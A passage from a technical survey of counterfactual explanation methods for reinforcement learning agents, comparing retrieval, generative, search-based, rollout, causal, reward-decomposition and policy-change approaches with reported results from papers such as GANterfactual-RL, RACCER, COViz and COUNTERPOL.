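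B is slightly closer to the original than A under the plain distance only because of the battery. B's charge differs from the original by 2 points and A's by 5, although the robot behaves the same at any charge of 20% or more. If charge were left out, both distances would be 2. A distance that doesn't take the policy into account can therefore pick an example based on differences that don't affect the decision.

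The log can also become outdated, because it records what the policy did at the time. If the robot has trained further since then, someone has to run the current policy on A and B to check that it would still take the corridor.

Retrieval is attractive mainly because the state it returns really happened. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, argue that this makes recorded cases inherently plausible, but they found that good counterfactuals, which they define as differing from the original case in at most two features, are scarce. One of their examples is an app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. For an 80 kg man who has had six units in an hour on an empty stomach, a good counterfactual is the same man drinking the same amount over an hour and a half. A bad one is a woman who had six and a half units over three hours after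 a full meal.

Keane and Smyth compared pairs of cases with different outcomes in 20 standard datasets. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features, and most pairs differed in more than four. Treating values within 1% of each other as equal produced more pairs with only one or two differences, but they usually remained very rare.

These percentages make retrieval look somewhat worse than it is, because a search needs only one good match per case. In the blood-alcohol data, 1.5% of 19 million pairs is about 285,000 good pairs for 9,291 cases. But many of the other datasets had almost no good pairs.

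Keane and Smyth's remedy is to reuse the good pairs that do exist. Their method uses the difference within a recorded pair as a hint about which features to change in a new case, then runs the model on the changed case, because the same change may not lead to a different decision there. Suppose the robot's log contains a good pair on a dry floor, where the robot took the detour with two people in the corridor and went straight through with one. Copying that change to the wet afternoon gives one person on a wet floor, where the corridor has a value of only 3, and the robot would still take the detour.

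A state can be real and close to the original and still be a poor answer if nothing connects the two. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) therefore looks for a chain of recorded cases that leads from one to the other. Its algorithm links any two cases that lie within a set distance. Each link's weight is its length multiplied by a penalty that grows as the data around its midpoint gets sparser. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight to a case that has the desired outcome, that the model is confident about, and that lies in a well-populated region. The user can delete links, such as those that would require a divorce. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, the path from a 0 to an 8 passed through a series of slightly different 0s.

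However, an agent cannot necessarily move through a chain of similar states. The robot's log may contain every battery level from 30% to 60%, which makes a dense path in both directions, but away from the charger its battery level can only fall. Gajcin and Dusparic point out more generally that two states of an agent can have similar features but be far apart in time.

Retrieval works least well with images. For *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues recorded 25 million time steps of an agent playing Space Invaders, a video game in which a ship shoots at rows of aliens. They then retrieved nearest unlike neighbours, measuring distance in the agent's internal representation of the screen. Some matches still showed a game that had just restarted, or one with many more or fewer aliens. Olson and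 colleagues think it is probably infeasible to record enough frames to explain any given state of a sufficiently complex game.

### Generating a state that never happened

Olson and colleagues' own method generates an image of the missing state. It first splits the agent's trained policy network in two. The first part, A, contains every layer except the last and turns the screen s into a list of 256 numbers, z = A(s). The second part, π, is the last layer, which turns z into a probability for each action. The list z is a latent representation, a compressed description of the screen that the network has learned.

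Olson and colleagues tried adjusting z until the foil became the most probable action, then drawing the screen that matched the new z. The results were unrealistic because the network that redraws screens from z was trained only on values of z that real screens produce. Between those values lie "holes" where its drawings make no sense. The full method adds the following networks.

| Network | What goes in | What comes out | Role |
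|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, E | The screen | 16 numbers | Describes the scene while leaving out whatever bears on the agent's choice |
| Discriminator, D | The encoder's 16 numbers | A guess at the agent's action probabilities | Pushes the encoder to leave that information out |
| Generator, G | The 16 numbers and a set of action probabilities | A screen | Draws the state |
| Wasserstein autoencoder, E_w and D_w | The agent's z | A 128-number version of z, and a way back to z | Provides a space with fewer holes to move through |

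The encoder and discriminator train against each other. The discriminator learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from the encoder's output, and the encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. Without this training, the generator would ignore the action probabilities, because it could redraw the screen from the encoder's output alone. Olson and colleagues compare the idea to an earlier network that encoded a flower's shape but not its colour, so that a user could ask for the same flower in another colour. The agent's action probabilities correspond to the flower's colour.

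To explain a decision, the method converts z into its 128-number version, z_w, and adjusts that by gradient descent to minimise

‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

where a′ is the foil. The first term keeps the new point near the original, and the second falls as the foil becomes more probable, so the formula has the same two parts as Wachter's loss. The method then converts the new point back into a z, reads off its action probabilities, and passes them to the generator with the encoder's description of the original scene. The user sees the original screen, the new one, and a version of the original with the differences highlighted.

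Some of the counterfactuals are easy to understand. In Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its cubes, one showed that the agent would have jumped up and to the left if it had already coloured the cube up and to the right. In Seaquest, a submarine game, an enemy had to appear on the left before the agent would turn around and fire.

Another Seaquest image contained two submarines, although no screen in the training data did. The generator drew the submarine in two positions, one based on the original scene and the other on the new action probabilities. Saulières shows a similar failure in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent supposedly moves left but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the screen. Small objects such as bullets also tend to vanish, because they cover so few pixels that getting them wrong adds little to the generator's training error. Olson and colleagues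 reduced this problem by ignoring very small errors, so that the many easy background pixels no longer dominated the training error. People rated the realism of the generated Space Invaders screens at 4.00 on average on a six-point scale, against 4.97 for real ones.

Olson and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. When they dropped the Wasserstein autoencoder and simply set the foil's probability slightly above that of the chosen action, the images looked just as good. The autoencoder therefore seems to help less with image quality than with supplying action probabilities that the agent might really produce.

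A more serious weakness is that the training does not ensure that the agent would take the foil when given the generated screen. The search guarantees at most that the foil is likely given the adjusted z, and the agent may encode the screen generated from it as a different z.

### Translating a screen from one action to another

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler, Olson and colleagues, 2023) uses the foil more directly. It borrows from image translation, in which a network can, for example, turn a horse in a photograph into a zebra and leave the field behind it unchanged. All the screens on which the agent moves left form one class of images, or domain, and all those on which it moves right form another. A counterfactual is the original screen translated from the domain of the fact to the domain of the foil.

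The method trains an existing translation system called StarGAN. Like every generative adversarial network (GAN), it has a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Three losses shape the generator:

- The adversarial loss is high when the discriminator can tell that the image is not a real screen.
- The classification loss is high when the discriminator, which also learns to predict the agent's action from a screen, predicts something other than the foil.
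- The reconstruction loss is high when translating the new screen back to the original action fails to restore the original screen. This discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action.

The system doesn't need access to the agent's internals, only a set of screens labelled with the agent's actions. Preparing that set takes care because an agent often repeats the same few sequences and uses some actions far more than others. Huber and colleagues made the agent act at random a fifth of the time to reach more varied screens, but excluded the screens where it did so. They also removed duplicates and balanced the number of screens per action. For one agent, skipping this preparation lowered validity from 59% to 45%.

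They compared their method with Olson's on three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and two Space Invaders agents, one of which could not see its own ship.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson's method | Pixel values unchanged, GANterfactual-RL | Pixel values unchanged, Olson's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, standard score | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
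| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its ship | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

GANterfactual-RL also took about 0.01 seconds per image, because it needs only one pass through the generator. Olson's method runs a gradient search for each image and averaged between 0.02 and 6 seconds.

With a validity of 46% to 70%, many of the images are false as explanations, since the agent would not take the foil action on the screen shown to the user. This is probably because the classification loss uses the discriminator's prediction of the agent's action rather than the agent itself. Running the agent on each image would catch the failures, but discarding them would leave a third to a half of the questions unanswered.

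Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, later tested both methods and got results that differed from the earlier ones. They used two driving tasks and three Atari games, with three agents for each. Olson's method failed to converge on the roundabout driving task. On the other tasks and games, its validity was 71% to 100%, and it beat GANterfactual-RL in 11 of 12 comparisons.

These images had high validity but were not good explanations. Samadi and colleagues saw Olson's method produce the same scenes repeatedly in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. If a generator has learned one screen on which the agent always moves left, it can return that screen whenever a user asks why the agent didn't move left. It would score 100% on validity, but the user would learn nothing about the situation they asked about. In Ms. Pac-Man, the method also changed over 90% of the pixels.

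These agents take the last four frames as input to detect motion, but GANterfactual-RL generates only one frame and copies it four times, so the input shows no motion. On the driving tasks, the method also moved other cars off the road.

Samadi and colleagues' own generator produces all four frames and uses the agent's real policy in its loss. It also receives a saliency map, and its training penalises changes to pixels that the map marks as unimportant. For a car that was accelerating on a motorway, the counterfactual for "slow down" surrounded it with cars in every lane. The method reached 94% to 100% validity on the motorway and in Pong, but only 39% to 57% in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. It also depends on an accurate saliency map, because if the map misses something the agent relies on, training discourages the generator from changing it.

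Even a valid image can mislead if it changes several things at once. For one Pong decision, Olson's method drew two paddles, faded the ball and changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1. If the agent takes the foil on this screen, a viewer cannot tell which change was responsible.

### Searching through the environment

A program can search for a counterfactual state instead of drawing one. It starts from the original state, tries sequences of actions in a simulator, and stops when it reaches a state where the agent would take the foil. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) presents a method of this kind. Any state found this way can occur, at least in the simulator, and comes with a list of actions that lead to it.

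RACCER judges each sequence of actions by three quantities, all of which should be low:

- **Reachability** is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- **Stochastic uncertainty** is the probability that the agent will *not* take the foil at the end of the sequence, given that chance events may intervene. The program estimates it by playing the same sequence several times (ten, in the experiments).
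- **Fidelity** is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose that sequence itself. The program converts the Q-values in each state into probabilities and multiplies the probabilities of the chosen actions.

Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door and prefers the blue key to the red one. The counterfactual "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" may be true, but it has low fidelity because it implies that the agent tends to choose the red key.

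The loss is a weighted sum of the three quantities. There are too many action sequences to try them all, so RACCER grows a tree whose branches are actions, extending the branches that look promising or that it has rarely tried. It then discards every state in which the agent would not take the foil and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss.

At the junction, using reachability instead of plain distance reverses the choice of state. Suppose that at most one person leaves the corridor per step and that the floor takes 30 steps to dry. Ignoring the battery, the robot could reach state A after waiting 2 steps, but it could not reach state B for at least 30. In the experiments with RACCER, the search went no further than 20 actions, and a search with that limit would never find B.

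A is also better on the other two quantities. If there is a one-in-five chance that somebody walks into the corridor during those 2 steps, A's stochastic uncertainty is 0.2, because one person on a wet floor is enough to make the robot take the detour. Thirty steps allow far more time for interruptions.

Calculating fidelity requires a Q-value for waiting, say 4.5. The softmax, the usual way to convert Q-values into probabilities, then gives waiting a probability of 0.27 with two people in the corridor and 0.25 with one. The fidelity of A is 1 − 0.27 × 0.25, or about 0.93, which is poor. A is quick to reach, but by waiting, which this robot would rarely do. For 30 waits, fidelity is almost 1. Each extra action multiplies in another probability, so longer sequences score worse on fidelity, which therefore partly repeats what reachability measures.

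Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column with nothing between them, and trees and walls can grow back. The second is Frozen Lake, where ice can stop the agent from moving.

| | Dragon world, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon world, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
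|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that got a counterfactual | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Realistic counterfactuals | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Validity | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |

RACCER's validity is perfect by design, since it discards every state that fails the validity check. The comparison also favours RACCER because GANterfactual-RL was built for images. The table more reliably shows that GANterfactual-RL always gives a counterfactual, which may be invalid, while RACCER gives none if it can't find a valid one.

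RACCER's failure to find a counterfactual is often informative. In 80 of the 123 failures in the dragon world, and 72 of the 77 in Frozen Lake, the foil was an action that a well-trained agent would never take. For instance, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, the agent never has a reason to move left. "There is no situation nearby in which it would do that" is a reasonable answer to a "why not" question, but a generator that always produces a counterfactual cannot return this answer.

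In the dragon world, the share of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals that were realistic fell to 47% for agents that had trained for only a tenth of the usual time. Gajcin and Dusparic had expected such a decline because an undertrained agent acts partly at random, which blurs the boundaries between domains. RACCER's counterfactuals remained realistic and valid, but RACCER found one for only 44% of questions in Frozen Lake.

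### Looking forward and rewriting the past

The first version of RACCER gives only forward-looking explanations, such as "if two people leave, the robot will take the corridor". Some researchers call these *prefactuals*, to distinguish them from explanations about the past, such as "if two people had left, the robot would have taken the corridor". Prefactuals help users decide what to do next, but a surprised user usually wants to know what had already gone differently from what they expected.

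One later variant, RACCER-Advance, searches ahead from the present state. Another, RACCER-Rewind, goes back a number of steps and searches for a different sequence of actions that would have led the agent to take the foil by now. For example, it might find that the robot would have met an empty corridor if it had first delivered a parcel upstairs. Both variants replace the tree search with a genetic search like the one Dandl and colleagues use for feature changes, and treat the three quantities as separate objectives.

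In August 2026, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic's *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* presented EARL, a software library that contains these three versions of RACCER and a form of GANterfactual-RL adapted to named features. The researchers tested all four on a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme, in which the agent manages five docking stations. At each step, it chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to move, up to ten. It loses reward mainly when a station runs short. Each state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station. From 306 states, the researchers chose the 100 in which the best and worst actions differed most in value.

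| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, tree search | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States explained (coverage) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed (sparsity) | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Training time | 14 to 16 hours | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under a millisecond | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |

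GANterfactual-RL suits a system that has to answer many questions immediately, as long as the policy doesn't change, which would require retraining. Training it takes as long as generating roughly 1,400 explanations with RACCER-Advance, so the search takes less total time when questions are occasional. But a person who has just seen the system do something odd may not want to wait half a minute for an answer, let alone three minutes.

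None of the methods produced a simple answer. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. In a simulation where weather and demand keep changing, a search that moves through time inevitably picks up differences unrelated to the decision.

The 99% coverage is also less impressive because the test did not specify a foil. There were about 250 possible actions, and the test accepted any state in which the agent chose a different one, so moving seven bikes instead of eight counted as a different decision. A manager who asks "why didn't you send bikes to station 3?" has a specific foil in mind, and RACCER might answer such questions much less often. In the grid worlds, where the test did specify the foil, it answered 75% to 81% of questions.

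### Unrealistic states and resettable simulators

GANterfactual-RL's plausibility figure of 82% depends on what counts as plausible. For a classifier, researchers usually compare a counterfactual with the training data. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that an agent has no such fixed dataset, so what "realistic" means for an agent is still unsettled. In the bike-sharing test, a plausible state had to satisfy three rules based on station capacity, such as that a station could not hold more bikes than it had room for. A state that satisfied all three could still be absurd, such as one with a blizzard and record demand for bikes.

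Plausibility rules can be stricter if someone writes them explicitly. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025), which looks for changes to planning problems, expresses plausibility as a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The formula differs between domains, so each new application needs someone who knows the domain well to write it.

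Searching through the environment avoids much of this work, because the environment already enforces its own rules. It also keeps effects consistent with their causes. If the two cleaners mopping the corridor left, a realistic simulator would show the floor eventually drying.

These methods need a simulator that a program can repeatedly set to any chosen state. Many simulators can only start from the beginning and run forward. Using EARL on the bike-sharing simulation required adding a function that restores an arbitrary intermediate state. Nobody can reset a real city or corridor this way. RACCER-Rewind must also restore a state from several steps back and then let events unfold differently.

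RACCER's search also tries only the agent's own actions. In the simplest case, the robot waits and the people leave by themselves, but a manager could ask them to leave or put a fan on the floor. Neither is one of the robot's actions, so RACCER would find the resulting states only if the simulator happened to produce them.

Any error in the simulator carries over into the explanation. Suppose the simulated cleaners leave the corridor one per step, but the real ones stay for an hour. The explanation "Wait two steps and the robot will take the corridor" would then be wrong, and the user would discover the error by waiting at the junction.

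## Changing the action, the goal or the past experience instead of the state

Some methods change the robot's action, its priorities or the experiences it learned from, and leave the junction as it was, with two people on a wet floor. They suit "why not" questions read as asking about outcomes or goals. A manager who wants to know how the corridor trip would have gone learns little from hearing that the robot would have entered the corridor if it had been empty.

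### Playing out both choices

The most direct way to compare the fact with the foil is to run the agent forward twice from the same state, once with each, and see what follows. Researchers call such a run a rollout. The answer depends on how long the agent has to stick with the foil and how the program describes the difference between the two runs.

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, let the user ask about a whole course of action. In their example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it meets a wall and then up. The program turns this foil into a policy by adding two sets of values:

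Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the agent's own Q-values, and Q_I gives the actions the user asked about a bonus slightly larger than needed to beat the agent's own choice. The bonus is multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the original state, so it is practically zero at d = 3σ. The agent therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to its own policy.

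COViz, the method that Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) present in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, forces a single action and then returns control to the agent's policy. It needs no extra training and works well for a car on a motorway, where one lane change is a complete decision. It would work less well at the junction, because the policy might turn the robot around after one forced step to the mouth of the corridor, and the manager would not see the corridor trip they wanted to see.

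The two methods also differ in how they present the difference between the paths. Van der Waa's program produces text. Classifiers translate each simulated state and action into concepts chosen by a designer, such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest", and the answer lists the concepts on the fact's path that are missing from the foil's path. This list can leave out the reason for the choice. If the robot's detour involves "long route" and the corridor involves "people in the way" and "wet floor", the answer contains only "long route". Van der Waa and colleagues also offer the symmetric difference, which lists the concepts unique to either path and would therefore include "people in the way" and "wet floor" as well.

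COViz produces video showing what would have happened if the agent had chosen its second-best action. At every step of a simulated drive, the program saves the state, forces that action, and lets the policy drive for seven more steps. It then reloads the saved state and continues with the action the agent preferred. In the video, a red rectangle represents the car that took the second-best action and moves away from the real car. If the number of steps is too small, the two cars hardly separate, but if it is too large, later decisions influence the outcome more than the one in question.

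Because COViz does this at every step, it produces far more pairs of rollouts than anyone could watch. To choose the most telling ones, it scores each state by

|V(last state after the fact) − V(last state after the foil)|

where V is the agent's own estimate of how much reward it can still collect from a state. In their studies, Amitai and colleagues showed the four highest-scoring pairs. However, if the agent's estimates overlook a danger, the moment when that danger matters may get a low score, although a safety engineer would most want to see it.

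The second-best action is not always the user's foil either. The car has five actions, so a passenger who expected it to brake may instead learn what would have happened if it had changed lanes. The problem doesn't arise when there are only two actions, as at the junction. Amitai and colleagues assume that the second-best action is usually the most informative comparison for non-experts, but their program also accepts other choices.

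Another difficulty is that van der Waa's program can miss unlikely outcomes when it follows the most probable path, taking the most likely next state at each step. Suppose the robot's penalty of 3 for a wet floor comes from a 10% chance of a fall, which has a penalty of 30. The most likely trip has no fall, so the comparison would make the wet floor seem harmless. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that a program could keep all the possible paths with their probabilities, but the user would then get a probability distribution over paths instead of a single sequence of events.

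### Following causes to the goal

A causal graph can take the place of the simulator. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls its graph an action influence model. The nodes are variables that describe the environment, and the arrows run from causes to effects. Each arrow is labelled with an action, because the effect occurs only when the agent takes that action. The final nodes represent rewards.

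Someone has to draw the arrows in the causal graph by hand, but the program estimates their strength. While the agent trains, the program records what each action did and fits an equation for each variable and action, often by simple linear regression. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can state the direction of causes much more easily than write a full model of the environment, and that the equations only need to be good enough for explanation.

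Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players put up buildings, train soldiers and attack each other. The agent has four actions and nine state variables. At one point it builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it didn't build a barracks. The program answers in four steps:

1. It reads the current state: 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks, 22 army units, 10 destroyed enemy units and 7 destroyed enemy buildings.
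2. It follows the arrows from the action the agent took. More supply depots allow more army units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings.
3. It follows the arrows from the foil. More barracks also allow more army units, with the same final effects. It then uses the equations to work out the best conditions for choosing the foil, which are the same as the current state except that there are 3 supply depots.
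4. It keeps only what differs, 1 depot against 3, and adds the goal that the action serves.

A template turns the result into a sentence: building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. For longer chains, the program keeps only the first and last links.

The sentence leaves out the most useful part of the calculation. "With three depots, the agent would have built a barracks" is a counterfactual about the state, and a player could use it to predict the agent's next move. But the number 3 comes from the influence model, and the procedure doesn't run the agent's policy in a game with three depots to see what it builds. The claim is therefore untested by the standard of validity that applies to other state counterfactuals.

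Madumal and colleagues tested whether their models could predict the agent's next action. Accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft, 86.0% at best in a pole-balancing task, and between about 70% and 74% at best in three other environments. It fell to 56.9% for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method can't represent accurately. If a model is wrong about nearly half of the agent's actions, its causal explanations may not describe the agent's decisions at all. Even the StarCraft task was easier than the full game, because it used only nine variables and assumed that effects are roughly linear.

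### Splitting the reward into reasons

The robot's Q-values show that it prefers the detour by 6.5, but they don't show why. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) divides the reward into types that a person can understand. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value. For the robot, the reward types might be speed, people and slipping.

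| Reward type | Corridor | Detour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 in favour of the corridor |
| People | −8 | 0 | 8 in favour of the detour |
| Slipping | −3 | 0 | 3 in favour of the detour |
| Total | −1 | 5.5 | 6.5 in favour of the detour |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column the reward difference explanation. With ten or more reward types it could overwhelm a reader, so they also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. Let Δ_c be the chosen action's advantage over the foil on reward type c, which is negative where the foil does better. The total disadvantage d is the sum of the sizes of the negative Δ_c, which is 4.5 here. The minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of positive Δ_c whose sum exceeds d. The "people" reward type contributes 8, which is more than 4.5, so the explanation includes only that type and leaves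 out slipping.

A second set contains the disadvantages that make all of those reasons necessary. The program adds up the chosen positive reasons except the smallest, then looks for the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds that sum. With only one positive reason, the sum is 0, so the robot's speed disadvantage of 4.5 is enough. The full explanation is that the corridor was faster, but the people in it mattered more.

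With one person in the corridor, the "people" reason would favour the detour by only 4, which is less than its speed disadvantage of 4.5. The program would then need to give both people and slipping as reasons, which together favour the detour by 7. So the explanation gets longer when the decision is closer.

The battery appears in neither explanation because at 60% it affects neither route, although the robot would have taken the corridor with a low battery and a dry floor. A reward decomposition describes the trade-off the agent made in this state, but doesn't show what would have changed its choice.

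The separate values are useful only if they describe the policy that the agent actually follows. An earlier method, HRA, updated each value as though the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues show the result in a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. An agent trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Collecting the treasure would have ended the game. The "treasure" value was calculated as if the agent could collect the treasure later, and the "gold" value as if it could still collect gold, so their sum included both rewards even though the agent collected neither.

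Their own algorithm first finds the best next action for the total reward, a⁺, and then moves every component towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward of type c that the agent just received and s′ is the state it reached. All the components therefore assume the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, for agents that store their values in a table, the components converge to the correct values for the best policy. For neural networks they have experiments but no such proof. In the grid, the learned components ended up very close to the true ones.

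The decomposition also revealed faults that the totals hid. In Lunar Lander, a standard test environment in which a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad, designers give small "shaping" rewards for progress, such as slowing down, as well as large rewards for landing and penalties for crashing. The decomposition showed that the shaping rewards governed almost all of the trained agent's decisions, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. In another case, the estimates for penalties, which can never be positive, had become very large positive numbers. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to early errors by the optimisation algorithm that training then amplified.

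Decomposition gives the agent's estimates and rollouts show events, so the two complement each other. Amitai and colleagues showed people both for cars with different rewards for speed, lane changes and keeping to the right, and people understood the cars' preferences better than with either alone. Combining them could also reveal a mistaken estimate, such as the −8 for two people who would have stepped aside.

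### Small corrections to a series of actions

Many agents choose a quantity, such as an engine's thrust, instead of picking from a short list. The foil is then rarely a single action. An insulin dose, for example, acts slowly and for a long time, so one different dose may not account for a bad hour. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a series of actions that stays close to the recorded one and earns a higher return. They measure the distance between the two series as

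D = Σ |a_i − a′_i| / (|a_i| + δ)

where a_i is the original action at step i, a′_i is the new one, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each term is roughly the proportional change at one step.

In one example, an agent adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin every three minutes for an hour and gets a return of 12.8 for keeping blood glucose near its target range. The best of three alternative dose sequences gets 13.7, at a distance of 1.13 from the original doses. Spread evenly over the 20 doses, the change is less than 6% per dose. This alternative also follows a rule that a doctor might set, to give 0.03 units whenever glucose falls below 100 mg/dL.

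The program trains a second policy rather than searching for each series separately. This policy collects the ordinary reward and, at the end of each series, receives a penalty of λD for straying from the original. The weight λ balances improvement against closeness, as in Wachter's loss. In a summary of the work for a general audience, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2025), Dong acknowledges that a signal for the whole series may give too little detail for training, especially over long periods.

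In Lunar Lander, the second policy found a better series of actions for 81% of the test recordings. However, running the original policy again, with no further training, beat the recorded return in 61% of cases, so some of the improvements may be due more to luck than to the altered actions. An earlier method by Tsirtsis and colleagues, for agents with a fixed list of actions, uses a causal model of the environment's randomness to deal with this problem. Dong and colleagues avoid needing such a model, but their comparison is less certain.

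Constraints can also rule out most of the good answers. When Dong and colleagues required the spacecraft's engines to stay off whenever it was barely moving sideways, the success rate fell to 31%, well below the rate from rerunning the original policy.

These counterfactuals show what would have gone better, which is useful to a doctor reviewing a poor result. They may not answer a "why not" question. If a patient asks why the agent didn't give two units at lunch, and two units would have been worse, a search restricted to improvements will never return that foil.

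### Changing the agent's priorities

Counterfactuals can also vary the agent itself. With two people on a wet floor, the corridor's value is 10 − 2w − 3, where w is the penalty for each person. This exceeds the detour's value of 5.5 only if w is below 0.75. The real penalty is 4, so a slightly lower one would not have changed the agent's choice.

This calculation assumes that the robot behaves as before once inside the corridor. A robot retrained with a penalty of 0.5 might drive differently there, so even the 10 might change.

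An agent that receives its current goal as an input needs no retraining, but finding a realistic example is harder. Gajcin and Dusparic, who include goals and objectives among possible counterfactuals, point out that realistic states usually come from a record of the agent following its policy. If the agent always pursues goal A in a certain situation, the record has no case of it pursuing goal B there. They also note that existing distance measures treat all changes alike, although changing an agent's goal may be much harder than changing a feature.

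COUNTERPOL, which Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, changes the policy directly. It looks for the smallest change that would make the agent perform at a chosen level, better or worse, by minimising

|J(π) − R_target| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here J(π) is the average return of the new policy π, R_target is the return the user chose, and π₀ is the original policy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and k sets the weight given to that difference.

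In one test, a Lunar Lander agent with an average return of 50 started slowly, dropped fast halfway down and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target return of 100, it descended evenly and landed further left, and with a target of 150 it also slowed down before landing. With a target of 0, it fell freely and landed outside the flags. In another test, the original agent was a two-legged walker that knelt on its right leg. It walked upright and faster with a higher target, and dragged itself along with a lower one. An engineer can compare the versions to see which behaviours lower the agent's return.

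The penalty for differing from π₀ kept the search from reaching distant targets, so Deshmukh and colleagues replace π₀ with the latest version of the policy at regular intervals. The penalty then limits the change in each stage but not the total change, so the word "smallest" is not quite accurate. They also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, the procedure is equivalent to trust-region optimisation, a common way of training agents, and the explanation is then a better-trained agent.

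COUNTERPOL targets a level of performance, but a surprised user usually asks about something the agent did. In March 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed replacing the return with a behaviour measure, m(π), which is any number calculated from a policy. For "why the detour rather than the corridor?", the measure would be the probability of the detour in that state minus the probability of the corridor. This would be about 0.997 with a softmax over the robot's Q-values, and the search would seek the smallest policy change that lowers it to, say, 0. The search would need no rollouts, because the measure depends only on the policy's probabilities in states chosen beforehand.

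For a single decision, this could give an empty answer. If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, the smallest change alters only the entry for that afternoon. The explanation would be that the robot would have taken the corridor if its policy had been to take the corridor in that state. In a neural network, changing the response to one state also changes the response to others, which at least shows which situations the network treats alike.

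The idea is more promising for patterns of behaviour. Rachum and colleagues built a measure of a simulated car's tendency to collide from six situations in which it had steered or accelerated into a crash. They imagine explaining that, to collide less, the car would have to choose "slower" more often and "faster" less often when another vehicle is close ahead, while driving almost unchanged elsewhere. This is still a proposal, because they have not implemented the search for such a policy. They warn that several policies may be equally close to the original, and that choosing the situations is hard. For example, a measure of overtaking based on cars 20 metres ahead could miss a policy that pulls out at 10 metres.

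### Removing experiences from the training history

A trained agent's preference for one action over another also comes from what happened to it in training. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) explains a driving agent's choices by its bad experiences, such as collisions, leaving the road or failing to give way. The agent stores its Q-values in a table, and the method logs every update to it. Replaying the log from the same starting table reproduces the trained agent exactly, so the method can leave out some updates and calculate what the agent would have learned without them.

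Irfan and colleagues ran the experiment in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent chose its steering and pedals every 0.2 seconds on a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. They compared three versions of the agent. The first used the full log, the second skipped all the bad experiences from the last part of training, and the third kept those experiences but removed their penalties. The first version reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, and the other two from none. In three of the five earlier stages of training, however, such as driving on a straight road, the number of successful starts differed by at most two between versions.

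The program then explained single decisions. It took a moment shortly before one of the altered versions failed, when the full version would have acted differently. It then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the full version's choice if the experiences or their penalties were removed. It found such a group for all 47 decisions, and in 46 cases the agent then chose the same action as the failing version. For 25 decisions, a single experience was enough. Removing the same number of bad experiences at random from elsewhere never changed the choice.

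In one case, the agent braked and steered left instead of driving straight with the throttle open. It had tried driving straight in the same state in training episode 435 and left the road.

| Version of the log | Preference for braking and steering left |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 |
| Without the penalty for leaving the road in episode 435 | 0.48 |
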